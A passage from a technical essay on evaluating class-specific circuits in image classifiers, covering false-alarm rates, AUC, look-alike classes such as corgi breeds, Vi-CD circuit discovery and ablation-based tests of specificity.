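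It would also help to give the full model the same advantage by adding a constant to its alligator logit until it labels 94% of the alligator pictures correctly, then comparing its false alarms with the circuit's. In the toy example, the full layer separates the two pictures much better than the two-channel circuit does, even though the circuit had the higher target accuracy. In the full layer, the lead of "crocodile" over "dog" is −1.65 for the half-hidden crocodile and −4.15 for the dog, a gap of 2.5, so adding 2 to the crocodile logit makes both labels right. In the circuit, the leads are 1.15 and 0.85, a gap of only 0.3.

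### Counting false alarms

In the notation already used for off-target accuracy, the false-alarm rate is

FAR(c) = (number of images in N_c that C_c labels c) / |N_c|

Calculating it takes almost no extra work, because anyone who has measured off-target accuracy already has the circuit's answer to every image in N_c and only needs to count how many of the wrong answers are c.

A false-alarm rate has the opposite weakness to target accuracy, because a circuit that never answers "crocodile" has a perfect rate of 0%. Subtracting one rate from the other deals with both problems:

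J(c) = CA(C_c, D_c) − FAR(c)

The first term is the hit rate, which is the target accuracy for one class. A circuit that always answers "crocodile" scores 100% − 100% = 0, and one that never does scores 0% − 0% = 0. Only a circuit that answers "crocodile" more often for crocodiles than for other images scores above zero.

A one-sided score can mislead, as measurements from network security show. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studies a classifier that sorts internet traffic into 34 classes, before and after pruning 80% of its weights. The pruned model labelled only 0.88% of attacks as harmless, down from 4.35%. Its F1 score for attacks, which combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are correct, rose slightly from 0.969 to 0.972. But balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on attacks and on harmless traffic, fell from 0.818 to 0.585. Calculated from these figures, the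 false-alarm rate on harmless traffic rose from about 32% to about 82%. The F1 score barely changed because nearly all the test traffic was attacks.

Class circuits have the reverse imbalance, with far more non-target images than target images. The ImageNet validation set contains 50 images of each class, so testing a crocodile circuit on the whole set involves 50 target images and 49,950 others. A false-alarm rate of only 1% would produce about 500 false alarms against at most 50 hits, so at least 90% of the images the circuit labels "crocodile" would show something else.

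The full model's false-alarm rate is a useful benchmark. If the model is 80% accurate on the 50,000 images, it makes 10,000 errors, each a false alarm for exactly one class. That averages ten false alarms per class, a rate of 0.02%. The table compares a typical class in such a model with a circuit that always gives the same answer and with a hypothetical circuit that has a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | Hits out of 50 | False alarms out of 49,950 | Hit rate − false-alarm rate | Share of "crocodile" labels that are right |
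|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "crocodile" | 50 | 49,950 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Circuit with 1% false alarms | 48 | about 500 | 95% | 9% |
| Full model, 80% accurate | 40 | 10 | 80% | 80% |

The circuit in the second row scores higher than the full model on the difference in rates. But it produces fifty times as many false alarms, so someone who used it to search a photo collection would find mostly photos of other things. The difference in rates is a good way to identify a circuit that always gives the same answer, but it doesn't reliably show whether a circuit is a usable detector among 1,000 classes.

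*Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt* makes the same calculation of about 500 false alarms. It therefore tests the extracted ImageNet detector on a reduced set with nine non-target images for every target image, the ratio in CIFAR-10. On 50 target and 450 other images, a 1% false-alarm rate gives four or five false alarms, so if the detector finds every target, more than 90% of its alarms are correct. Using the same ratio makes results from different datasets comparable, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform on the full list of classes. The false-alarm rate is the same at either ratio, so it should always be reported with the share of correct alarms.

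Balanced tests rule out circuits that always give the same answer. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) splits a ten-class classifier into modules and tests every module on every class.

Each test draws half its images from one class and half from the other nine, so a module that always gives the same answer would score 50%. The first three modules score between 96.7% and 98.5% on the tests for their own classes, so they label at most about 7% of the other images as their own class.

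The same modules score about 44% on classes other than their own, as any good single-class detector would. When a perfect detector for class 0 takes the test for class 1, it rejects all the class 1 images, which are half the test, and wrongly accepts the one ninth of the other half that belongs to class 0. It is right on the remaining 8/18 of the images, or 44.4%. The study cites the low scores as further evidence that each module can recognise only a single class, but they follow from the high scores on the modules' own classes and add no new evidence.

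All these measures depend on the circuit's final label, so an unsuitable offset can ruin them even if the circuit has useful information. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, avoids this problem. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as one moves the threshold on the target logit. The area under it is

AUC(c) = P(z_c(x) > z_c(x′)) + ½ P(z_c(x) = z_c(x′))

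where z_c is the target logit, x a random target image and x′ a random non-target image. It is the probability that a crocodile picture gets a higher crocodile logit than a picture of something else, with ties counting half. Adding a constant to the logit changes nothing. An empty circuit has an AUC of 0.5, because its logit is the same for every image. The two-channel toy circuit gives 2.8 to the first crocodile picture and 0.9 to the dog, so its AUC on this pair is 1, even though it labels both "crocodile".

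AUC and the false-alarm rate measure different things, so a careful test would report both. A high AUC with a high false-alarm rate indicates that the circuit has the relevant information but is biased toward the target class. An AUC near 0.5 indicates that the target logit doesn't separate the class from the rest. Non-target images far outnumber target images, so even with an AUC of 0.99, the average crocodile picture ranks below about 500 of the 49,950 non-crocodile pictures.

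A full table of answers contains the most information. For the circuit of class c, let M_c(k, j) be the share of images of class k that get the label j. If every class has the same number of images, the average of M_c(k, k) over all the non-target classes is the off-target accuracy, and the average of M_c(k, c) is the false-alarm rate. The circuit assigns the remaining non-target images to some third class. For the certified relevance circuits, 99% of non-target images are divided between false alarms and third classes in unknown proportions. If most of them went to one third class, such as "umbrella", the circuit would have a default answer like the one in the earlier toy classifier, and its low off-target accuracy would not indicate bias towards crocodiles.

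### Testing one output in the intact network

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, built a correction for false alarms into their method for finding circuits. They extracted one circuit for each of the 1,000 output units in AlexNet, an older convolutional network.

The method scores individual weights. For each image in a small set from the target class, it multiplies a weight's activation by the gradient of the target logit with respect to that activation. The product estimates how much the weight contributed to the logit, and its average over the images is the weight's importance. Four images per class were enough for a stable ranking. The method then sets weights to zero, starting with the least important, first in the fully connected layers near the output and then in the convolutional layers.

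Pruning stops when a score called circuit substitution accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. The score is computed by running the intact network and replacing only the target class's logit with the one from the pruned circuit. It equals the hit rate (the fraction of target images that the network then labels correctly) minus the false-alarm rate (the fraction of other images that it labels as the target class). A circuit whose output is always high or always low would therefore score zero.

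Andrade and Konkle also noticed that pruning can shift the whole range of a circuit's output up or down. They therefore added a bias to each circuit's target logit and chose its value to maximise the score. The same correction fixed the two-channel toy circuit. They fitted the bias and chose the amount of pruning on 20 images per class, then tested the finished circuits on 30 new images per class.

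The circuits scored 47.5% on average, about 91% of the unpruned network's 52.3%. Average sparsity was 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points across classes. The method prunes towards higher sparsity, so this figure is the share of weights removed, and an average circuit keeps more than half of the network. A pruned AlexNet can evidently compute a useful signal for one class without depending on a constant answer, though most of the circuits overlap heavily.

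These circuits score below the full network, while the certified circuits of Anani and colleagues score far above it. Andrade and Konkle deliberately pruned until the score dropped, so their procedure should produce a score slightly below the full network's. The two studies also use different networks and different tests, so the difference in scores may not be due to the penalty for false alarms.

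In the toy layer, the dog picture has a crocodile logit of 0.9 when only scales and water are kept. A keep-only test compares this with the circuit's own dog logit of 0.05, which produces a false alarm. In a substitution test, the dog logit comes from the intact network and is 3.05, so the answer is "dog". The same circuit can therefore fail completely at discrimination when it runs alone but do well in the intact network, where the evidence for other classes is still present.

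Substitution is the right way to test whether a circuit computes a good crocodile signal, but it can't measure isolation, because the other 999 logits come from the full network whatever the circuit contains. It can also mix logits on different scales. Qi and colleagues warn that swapping an output from one network into another can make comparisons between classes unreliable, and a pruned circuit differs from the intact network in a similar way. Adding a bias corrects for a shift in the circuit's logits, but not for a change in their spread.

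The penalty for false alarms may also be mild. The test set has 30 images of the target class and 29,970 others. If the second fraction in the score is a share of those 29,970 images, a circuit with 300 false alarms loses only one percentage point. Average scores near those of the full network are consistent with few false alarms, but the number of false alarms per circuit would be more informative.

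Qi and colleagues made a much larger correction by attaching a small trained network, a "head", to each masked classifier. The head takes all N class outputs, passes them through a layer of N units, and produces one probability that the image belongs to the target class. It adds (N + 1)² parameters, which is 121 for ten classes and about a million for 1,000. The resulting module can be a good detector, but part of its ability to reject other classes may come from the head's training and not from the original network. A single fitted bias is much safer for a claim about what the original network computes.

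### Look-alike classes

ImageNet has separate classes for two breeds of corgi, the Pembroke and the Cardigan. A Pembroke circuit can reject an umbrella using any feature that dogs have and umbrellas lack. It can reject a Cardigan only by using one of the few features that differ between the breeds, such as the Cardigan's long tail.

Pruning is likely to remove a channel for long tails, even though it helps separate Pembrokes from Cardigans. The channel is mostly inactive on Pembroke photographs and lowers the Pembroke logit when it does respond. Like fur in the crocodile example, it matters only on pictures that the discovery method never uses. Fur and pointed ears raise the Pembroke logit on every Pembroke photograph, so a scoring rule will rank them highly, but they also raise the Cardigan logit and do little to separate the breeds.

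An average over all classes hides confusion between similar classes. Suppose a Pembroke circuit labels all 50 Cardigans in the validation set "Pembroke" and makes no other false alarms. Its false-alarm rate is 50 out of 49,950, or 0.1%. That lowers the difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the AUC could still be about 0.999. These averages make the circuit look like an excellent Pembroke detector, but it detects corgis in general and can't tell a Pembroke from a Cardigan. A circuit that labelled every dog a Pembroke would have a false-alarm rate of about 12%, because roughly 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

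The choice of non-target images can make the test even easier to pass. If a researcher samples 20 non-target classes at random, the chance that the Cardigan is among them is only 2%. Using ImageNet-A for the non-target images also makes the test easier, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose its 200 classes so that confusing any two would be a glaring error. They say that confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier, for example, would reveal less about a classifier's faults. A low false-alarm rate on ImageNet-A would show that an alligator circuit rejects candles and cats, but not that it rejects crocodiles.

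A better test would report false alarm rates separately for near and far classes, along with the highest rate for any single class. Researchers could choose the near classes using ImageNet's hierarchy of categories, or choose the classes that the full model most often mistakes for the target. The full model also confuses corgi breeds, so its errors should be the baseline. If it labels 20% of Cardigans "Pembroke" and the circuit labels 60% of them "Pembroke", the circuit has lost much of the information that the full model uses to tell the breeds apart.

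## How generic features get into a class circuit

A Pembroke circuit that labels every Cardigan "Pembroke" must consist largely of features that both breeds share. Researchers include such features unintentionally, through ordinary decisions about which images to use, how to score the components and how many to keep in each layer.

### Images of one class provide no contrast

Discovery usually runs on photographs of the target class alone. Every crocodile photograph contains edges, so an edge channel is active on all of them and gets a high average score. The channel is just as active on photographs of zebras and umbrellas, but discovery doesn't use them.

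A toy layer with four channels illustrates the problem. The table gives each channel's average activation on three sets of pictures and its weight in the crocodile logit.

| Channel | Crocodile photos | Same photos, crocodile painted out | Lizard photos | Weight for "crocodile" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Water | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Legs | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Long snout | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

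The activation rule uses only the first column of numbers, so it ranks edges first and legs second, with water and snout tied for last. A circuit made of the top two channels would respond identically to lizards and crocodiles.

In a layer this simple, relevance is activation times weight. The scores are 2.0 for snout, 1.5 for legs, 0.8 for water and 0.5 for edges, so the top two channels are now snout and legs. This is a better crocodile circuit, but it still includes legs because the crocodile photographs don't show that lizards have legs too.

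The difference between activity and contribution is large in real networks. Rajaram and colleagues compared the most active neurons for a concept with those chosen by their contribution-based method and found little overlap. Removing the most active neurons reduced accuracy, but removing the ones chosen by contribution reduced it much more.

A channel can also have positive relevance without ever changing the answer. The edge channel adds 0.5 to the crocodile logit, but it may add 0.5 to the other 999 logits as well. Scoring each channel by its effect on the crocodile logit's lead over the others would then give the edge channel a score of zero. This correction works only near the output. In an early layer, an edge channel supplies part of the input to the snout channel, so it still has a large effect on the crocodile logit's lead, and it has a similar effect for hundreds of other classes.

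### A fixed share of every layer

Anani and colleagues keep the same fraction K of the channels in each block. A crocodile circuit with K = 0.70 therefore has to include 179 of the 256 channels in the first block, where features are simplest and most widely shared, even if only 50 matter for crocodiles.

Some sharing follows from the number of classes and the size of the circuits. If discovery keeps a fraction K of a layer for each of N classes, the average channel in that layer belongs to K × N circuits. With 1,000 classes, that is 700 circuits at K = 0.70 and 100 at K = 0.10. For the circuits to have no channels in common, K could be at most 1/1,000, or two channels in the last block and a quarter of a channel in the first.

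Certification can drop more channels from one block than from another, so the blocks can differ in size, but the average still applies. If circuits for all 1,000 classes were as large as the certified relevance circuits, with K = 0.34, the average channel would belong to 340 of them. It could matter much more in some of those circuits than in others, but membership in the crocodile circuit alone would not be enough to call a typical channel a crocodile feature.

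The fixed share is also a problem in the last block. Features there are more specific, but a circuit with K = 0.70 takes 1,434 of the 2,048 channels, and recognising a crocodile seems unlikely to require so many. Once the useful channels run out, the method fills the remaining places with the next-highest-scoring channels.

Both Anani et al. and Rajaram et al. list the fixed number of components per layer as a limitation of their methods. Keeping only the components that score above a threshold would remove those included just to fill the quota, but an edge channel with a high score would still pass.

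### Why stable features need not be specific

Certification works well for removing features that depend on a few unusual photographs, but it keeps features that are useful for every class. Those features are present in every random subset of the crocodile photographs, so the runs select them consistently.

A rough calculation shows that the procedure can even favour generic features over specific ones. With about 20 of the 50 photographs in each run, a channel's average score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.17 times the standard deviation across photographs. To be selected in 98% of runs, which is about what the statistical test requires, a channel's mean score must exceed the cutoff by about 2.1 of these smaller deviations, or 0.36 times the spread across photographs. (This treats the scores as roughly normal and the cutoff as fixed.)

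Suppose the cutoff is 1.5. An edge channel has a mean score of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With that spread, the mean must be at least 1.68, so the channel passes. A channel for open jaws scores 4 on the half of the photographs where the crocodile's mouth is open and 0 on the rest. Its mean and standard deviation are both 2.0, and with that spread the mean must be at least about 2.23, so the channel fails. An ordinary run on all 50 photographs would keep both channels and rank the jaw channel higher, but certification keeps only the edge channel.

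This may explain why certification made off-target accuracy collapse under the relevance rule, fall modestly under activation and rise under rank. Generic channels are active on nearly every photograph, so rules based on activity should select them consistently and certification should keep them. Under the relevance rule, a generic channel's contribution to the crocodile logit can be positive on one photograph and negative on the next. When the circuit is large, many of the last channels selected contribute close to zero on average, and small changes in the photographs will reorder them. Certification would then remove mostly these near-zero channels.

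This explanation is an inference from how the rules work, and circuit size or a bias towards the target class could also explain the pattern. Anani and colleagues offer a related reason for one part of it. They think rank scores are flatter, so fewer channels are clearly unstable and certification removes fewer. Counting how many of the 100 class circuits include each certified channel would test the inference. If it is right, most channels in the activation and rank circuits should appear in the circuits of nearly all the classes, and the relevance circuits should contain far fewer such channels.

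The preprint of *Certified Circuits* also compares each circuit discovered on the shifted datasets with the one from ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same class. Certified circuits generally matched better than uncertified ones, though on ImageNet-O both kinds varied widely between classes. Anani and colleagues interpret the better match as convergence on an invariant core that captures the concept. This result needs the same caution as the earlier one on stability, because a core of edge and texture channels would be at least as invariant. Blurred or unusual crocodile photographs still have edges and textures.

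Results from vision transformers also suggest that stable components are not necessarily specific to a class. Żukowska and colleagues ran their discovery method repeatedly on the same classes. Among dog breeds, even the connections that appeared in every run for one breed overlapped heavily with those for another.

### What pictures of features can show

Anani and colleagues, however, have evidence that certification removes some generic features. They publish pictures of the features that selected channels respond to, sorted by whether certification kept the channel, abstained on it or excluded it. For the digital-watch class, the dropped channels include ones that respond to hands and wrists. Hands appear in photographs of many things besides watches, so dropping these channels does make the circuit more specific.

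But certification should be good at removing hands and wrists. Some photographs show a watch on an arm and others show it on a table, so the score for a wrist channel varies and the votes split, as they did for the crocodile's open jaws. A channel for straight edges or high contrast would be active on both kinds of photograph. The removal of wrists is therefore good evidence that certification removes context found in only some photographs, but weak evidence about whether it removes features found in all of them.

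A figure can show only a few of the 3,840 candidate channels, and the published examples are the most active channels in each category rather than a random sample. They show that certification sometimes removes a feature unrelated to the object, but they can't be used to estimate how many generic features remain. Even if a random sample of 60 certified channels contained no generic features, the 95% upper confidence bound on their share among all certified channels would be about 5%.

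Showing only a channel's strongest responses can also make it look more specific than it is. A channel whose top examples are all watch faces may respond half as strongly to clocks, coins and car wheels. Judging whether the channel is specific to watches requires looking at its weaker responses to other classes.

### Vi-CD and object-free copies

Żukowska and colleagues get contrast from the object-free copies that they also use in their keep-only test. Their discovery method is called Vi-CD.

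A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and keeps a running total of numbers for each patch, called the residual stream. Every attention head and MLP block takes the current total as input and adds its own output to it. A component's input is therefore the sum of everything that earlier components have added. Each term in the sum is a connection from an earlier component to a later one, and the method relies on being able to change one term while leaving the others alone.

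The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect 128 photographs of the target class that the full model classifies correctly.
2. Pair each one with its object-free copy, taken from an existing dataset called ForAug.
3. Run the model on both pictures and record what each component adds to the residual stream.
4. Take the connections one at a time and give each the value it has on the object-free copy. If the target logit difference suffers less than a set threshold, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise restore the original value.
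5. When every connection has had its turn, the ones that still have their original values are the circuit.

In symbols, the input to component v is

in(v) = Σ [i · r(x) + (1 − i) · r(x′)], summed over the earlier components u

where x is the original photograph, x′ is the object-free copy, r is what component u adds to the stream, and i is 1 if the connection from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it is not.

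To keep the search manageable, Żukowska and colleagues treat all the heads in an attention layer as one receiver, but each head as a separate sender. By a count from their list of connection types, this leaves 2,041 connections in ViT-B, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, so a circuit with 10% of them has about 200.

Each replacement is permanent, so the result can depend on the order of the search. If two connections do the same job, Vi-CD can delete the first without loss because the second is still in place, but it then has to keep the second. Żukowska and colleagues accept that a class may have several valid circuits and suggest that circuit discovery samples from them.

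The phrase "target logit difference" can mean the target logit's margin over the other logits or the drop in the target logit when a connection changes. The choice affects whether generic features stay in the circuit. A connection that raises every logit equally doesn't change the margin, so Vi-CD would prune it under the first meaning but could keep it under the second.

Żukowska and colleagues tested Vi-CD on ViT-B and on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and compared it with two faster methods from language-model research. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing each connection without actually replacing it. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, which makes the estimate more reliable when the network is far from linear. They also pruned connections at random as a lower bound.

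Vi-CD's circuits were about ten times sparser than EAP-IG circuits of similar accuracy. On ViT-B, EAP barely beat random pruning at most sizes. EAP-IG beat EAP on both models, and using 3, 5 or 10 points made little difference. On OpenCLIP, the other methods had low accuracy until they kept a much larger share of the connections. Vi-CD needs more compute because it has to test every connection at least once with a real replacement.

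The comparison isn't entirely even because the gradient methods scored connections by their effect on the target logit, while Vi-CD used the target logit difference. If these objectives differ, that may explain part of the gap. The number of classes is also unclear. The main text describes circuits for every ImageNet class, but the appendix mentions the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and lists pruning thresholds for 20 classes. Still, a tenfold gap is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

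The benchmark scores each class circuit on images of its own class, which is the important point for specificity. The results show that Vi-CD finds smaller circuits that still recognise the target. Smaller circuits reduce the unavoidable overlap between classes, but at 200 connections per class, the average connection would still belong to about 98 of 1,000 class circuits.

### Zeroing and replacement compared

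If the circuit is empty, zeroing every connection makes the network produce the same output for every picture. Replacing every connection with its value from the object-free copy instead produces the network's output for that copy, which might be "lakeside" for a crocodile on a riverbank and something else for a crocodile in a zoo.

An empty circuit can therefore score well above zero under replacement. For example, a model may classify a putting green with no ball on it as "golf ball". If it does so on 20% of the object-free copies, the empty circuit scores 20%. Suppose a golf-ball circuit reaches 90% on the original photographs and the full model reaches 100%. The faithfulness formula then gives (90 − 20) / (100 − 20), or about 0.88. Without the empty circuit's score, a reader might attribute to the circuit some accuracy that comes from the background.

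Replacement also makes it harder for a circuit to succeed by always giving the same answer. The network starts from a realistic scene with evidence for other labels, and the circuit has to add enough evidence for "crocodile" to outweigh it. Zeroing removes much of this competing evidence. A circuit could still be biased under replacement, for example if it mostly signalled that some animal had appeared and the network turned this into "crocodile". Running the circuit on zebra photographs and their zebra-free copies would reveal such a bias, as well as any failure of isolation.

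In the toy table, painting out the crocodile leaves edges at 5 and water at 2, so swapping in the copy's values changes nothing and Vi-CD would prune both. Żukowska and colleagues argue more generally that background is the same in both pictures, so connections that respond only to it have no difference to transmit. Legs are also generic, but they fall from 3 to 0, which lowers the crocodile logit by 1.5, so they stay in the circuit with the snout.

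Vi-CD compares an image containing an object with the same image after the object is painted out. This comparison filters out features of the scene but keeps features that the target shares with other objects. Painting out a Pembroke corgi removes its fur, ears and legs from the image, along with whatever distinguishes it from a Cardigan corgi, so all of these features can enter the circuit.

Comparing crocodile photographs with lizard photographs would have the opposite result. Legs are at 3 in both, so their contribution cancels. Water is at 2 for crocodiles and 0 for lizards, so it remains, even though it isn't part of a crocodile. Ideally, the comparison would replace the crocodile with a lizard and keep the water, so that only the snout differed. Żukowska and colleagues mention related work that uses inpainting to substitute individual attributes, which they think could help find circuits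 for concepts. Similar inpainting could turn a Pembroke into a Cardigan, though it would have to get small details such as the tail right.

When a connection is pruned under replacement, the rest of the network still uses the edge channels' output on the object-free copy, so the network may still need that connection. A circuit found by zeroing pruned connections has to include every generic feature it needs. The two tests can therefore produce very different circuits from the same network without either being wrong.

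### Earlier methods and circuits for concepts

Extracting a part of the network for each class predates these methods. Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, extracted a compressed subnetwork for each class and aimed to keep its predictions about as good as the full model's. A subnetwork can be compressed and still predict well while sharing many features with those of other classes. Hu and colleagues explicitly allow sharing, so one unit can belong to the subnetworks for both "panda" and "tabby".

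Rajaram and colleagues developed a method called Cross-Layer Attribution, which looks for neurons that strongly affect each other. For neuron m in one layer and neuron n in the next, the score is

score(m, n) = |a(m)| × (how fast the output of n changes with a(m))

averaged over the example images, where a(m) is the activation of m. The first factor is high if m is active, and the second if n is sensitive to it. The method starts with the k neurons in the first layer that have the highest total scores with the layer above. In each later layer it picks the k neurons with the highest total scores with the neurons already chosen below. It then sweeps back and forth through the layers, choosing again each time, until the circuit stops changing.

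A "tabby" circuit is a group of neurons that influence each other strongly on pictures of tabby cats. The score doesn't involve a class logit, so generic neurons could easily form such a group. What the circuit represents depends on the choice of images. When Rajaram and colleagues ran the method on 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, they got a circuit for cars in general that included all the neurons in the car circuit Olah and colleagues had traced by hand.

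Rajaram and colleagues built a dataset called CatFish to test their circuits on other classes. Each picture combines two ImageNet classes on a plain background, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pajamas, and the pair is the label. The dataset has 20 labels made from 10 classes. The researchers trained InceptionV1 on these pictures. For each of the 10 classes, they then found a circuit in the last three layers and blocked it. If the tabby circuit is specific, accuracy should fall on every label that includes a tabby and stay the same on the rest.

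Accuracy fell sharply on the labels that included the ingredient. It rose slightly on the others because the model stopped choosing the blocked labels by mistake. With the sports-car circuit blocked, the model divided its answers for "sportscar-loafer" pictures about equally among all the labels that included a loafer. This is much better evidence for specificity than accuracy on the target alone, but the test is easy to pass. The 10 ingredients were picked by hand to differ in meaning, so a "tabby" circuit made of general cat features would pass. The test also left out the early layers, where most sharing takes place.

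In *Granular Concept Circuits* (ICCV 2025), Kwon, Lee and Choi look for circuits that represent concepts such as "flag" or "clock" instead of classes. They claim their method has "concept specificity" and mark the method of Rajaram and colleagues as lacking it.

Their method starts from a single picture and selects each neuron whose activation on that picture is in the top 1% of its activations across all pictures. Unlike the activation rule, this compares the picture with others, so an edge channel that is about equally active everywhere will seldom be selected. The method then moves forward through the network from each selected neuron. It adds a neuron in the next layer if switching off the first neuron clearly lowers the second one's activation and the two share enough of the pictures that activate them most. The number of neurons per layer is not fixed. One photograph of a scoreboard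 yields 17 circuits, including one each for sky, flags and clocks.

Kwon and colleagues took 100 random ImageNet pictures, switched off all the neurons in each picture's circuits, and measured the logit. In ResNet-50, the average fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Switching off equally many neurons outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.12, and switching off random neurons lowered it to 15.66. The circuits therefore contain neurons that matter for the logit. But this test removes all of a picture's circuits together, so it can't show that the flag circuit affects only flags. That would require removing one circuit and measuring the effect on pictures with and without flags.

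Their other evidence is a study with 33 participants, who rated the circuits from 1 to 5. The average was 3.65 for relevance to the picture, 4.0 for covering its different concepts and 4.45 for representing what several pictures had in common. People can judge whether a circuit's example pictures look alike, but they can't tell from those pictures whether the network also uses the circuit for something else.

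Even if a circuit is specific to one concept, it may not be specific to one class. Kwon and colleagues found a "wheel" circuit common to tanks, minibuses and moving vans, and a circuit for radiating patterns common to daisies and peacocks. They present this sharing as a strength of the method. A circuit can be useful for every wheeled vehicle in ImageNet because it is very specific to wheels.

### Whether fur belongs in a dog circuit

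A serious objection to treating generic features as contamination is that the network may use them to recognise the class. If it uses fur to recognise a Pembroke, a faithful account of how it does so has to include fur. Removing fur from the circuit because other dogs have it would make the account less faithful, even though it would be more specific.

This objection is especially strong for CatFish. Its 20 labels each combine two of 10 ingredients, so the average ingredient appears in four labels. A network can recognise "tabby-pajama" by detecting a tabby, detecting pajamas and combining the two. Rajaram and colleagues found that the circuit for such a label overlaps heavily with the combined circuits for its ingredients. Removing every neuron that also serves another label might leave only the final step of the "tabby-pajama" circuit, which combines its parts. The network recognises the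 label even though no collection of neurons is specific to it. A network could recognise ordinary classes this way too, for example a crocodile as a certain combination of scales, teeth, legs and water.

A fur feature in a circuit for "Pembroke" helps explain why the network's answer was an animal and not an umbrella, but not why it was "Pembroke" rather than "Cardigan", because both breeds have fur. If a researcher presents a circuit with this feature as the mechanism for recognising Pembrokes, most of what a reader learns from it will be about dogs in general.

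The reply is right about explanation, but it doesn't justify deleting fur from the circuit. Anani and colleagues' definition of a specific circuit is inconsistent about whether to include fur, which predicts the target class but also helps the network recognise other classes. A circuit that has to run the network by itself needs fur, while an explanation of the choice between two corgi breeds needs only the features that differ between them. One could keep the full circuit and mark the components whose values change when a Cardigan replaces the Pembroke in the picture. The marked components would explain the choice of breed, and the rest would still show how the network recognised a dog.

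## Removing a circuit and seeing which classes suffer

Marking the components that a Pembroke circuit shares with other breeds doesn't show whether those breeds depend on it. The removal test can show this if the experimenter measures accuracy on Cardigans, zebras and umbrellas as well as on Pembrokes. Doing this for every class's circuit in turn gives a square table with one row per removed circuit and one column per tested class. The entry for circuit c and class k is

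L(c, k) = accuracy on class k with the full model − accuracy on class k without circuit c

The diagonal entries, L(c, c), are the losses of the circuits' own classes. If no other class needs circuit c, the rest of its row is close to zero. The specificity gap reduces the row to one number:

gap(c) = L(c, c) − (1/(N − 1)) Σ L(c, k), summed over the classes k other than c

where N is the number of classes. The table below is an invented example with three classes and losses in percentage points.

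| Removed circuit | Crocodile | Zebra | Umbrella | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile | 70 | 4 | 2 | 70 − 3 = 67 |
| Zebra | 60 | 64 | 56 | 64 − 58 = 6 |
| Umbrella | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The crocodile circuit is specific and the zebra circuit is generic, but removing them causes similar losses on their own classes, 70 and 64 points. Testing each circuit only on its own class would therefore miss the difference. The umbrella circuit, like the zebra circuit, has a small gap between its own-class and other-class losses, but removing it doesn't hurt performance on any class, including umbrellas. Reports of the gap should therefore always include the own-class loss.

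We can also read the table by column, which fixes the class and compares circuits. Zebras lose 64 points without their own circuit and an average of 2.5 without another class's, a gap of 61.5, even though the zebra circuit is the generic one. That circuit's damage to other classes appears in the umbrella column, where the gap is 3 − 29 = −26. Only a row's gap describes a particular circuit, although the row gaps and the column gaps both average 25 over the whole table.

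As with false alarms, the average over other classes can hide severe damage to one look-alike class. Some entries can be negative, because removing a circuit can raise accuracy on a class. For example, a badly damaged network that classifies every image as an umbrella has perfect accuracy on umbrellas.

### What removing single units showed

Two studies from 2018 removed single units and reached different conclusions, largely because one measured overall accuracy and the other measured accuracy on each class. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the damage from removing a unit with the unit's class selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the rest. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, removing highly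 selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. Removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy but significantly reduced accuracy on some classes, and the unit's selectivity predicted that reduction reasonably well. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 50 points on each of five classes out of 1,000 equally common ones, and leaves the rest unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 points.

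*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews this dispute and points out that the class that suffers is not always the one the unit prefers, which is another reason to distrust discovery methods that rank channels by activity. Gains in other classes can also cancel the losses. The review also describes experiments that removed units cumulatively and suggested that selectivity is beneficial, contrary to the single-unit results. The results may differ because other units can compensate for a single missing one.

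Some classes also lose accuracy more easily than others. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10% or 25% of the filters in convolutional layers of VGG-19, an older image classifier, without looking for class circuits. Some classes still lost much more accuracy than average when filters were removed from one layer, and much less when they were removed from another. A large loss for crocodiles after removing the crocodile circuit could therefore mean only that accuracy on crocodiles is easily disrupted. Measuring the loss for crocodiles after removing other classes' circuits would show whether this is the case.

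### Backup pathways

Suppose a network can recognise a crocodile by either its teeth or its scales alone. A circuit that contains only the teeth pathway passes the keep-only test perfectly, but removing it does not impair recognition because the scales pathway still works. If the network instead needs both teeth and scales, the teeth pathway fails the keep-only test, but removing it prevents recognition.

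| The network needs | Circuit contains | Keep-only accuracy | Loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth or scales | Teeth | 100% | 0 points |
| Teeth or scales | Both | 100% | 100 points |
| Teeth and scales | Teeth | 0% | 100 points |
| Teeth and scales | Both | 100% | 100 points |

Methods that search for the smallest sufficient circuit tend to produce the case in the top row. Vi-CD, for example, keeps only one of two duplicate connections, and Żukowska and colleagues find that repeated runs on the same class return circuits that only partly overlap. Removing one of these circuits could leave performance on the class almost unchanged. Removing the union of circuits from many runs would be a fairer test of whether the class depends on them, though a larger removal also does more general damage.

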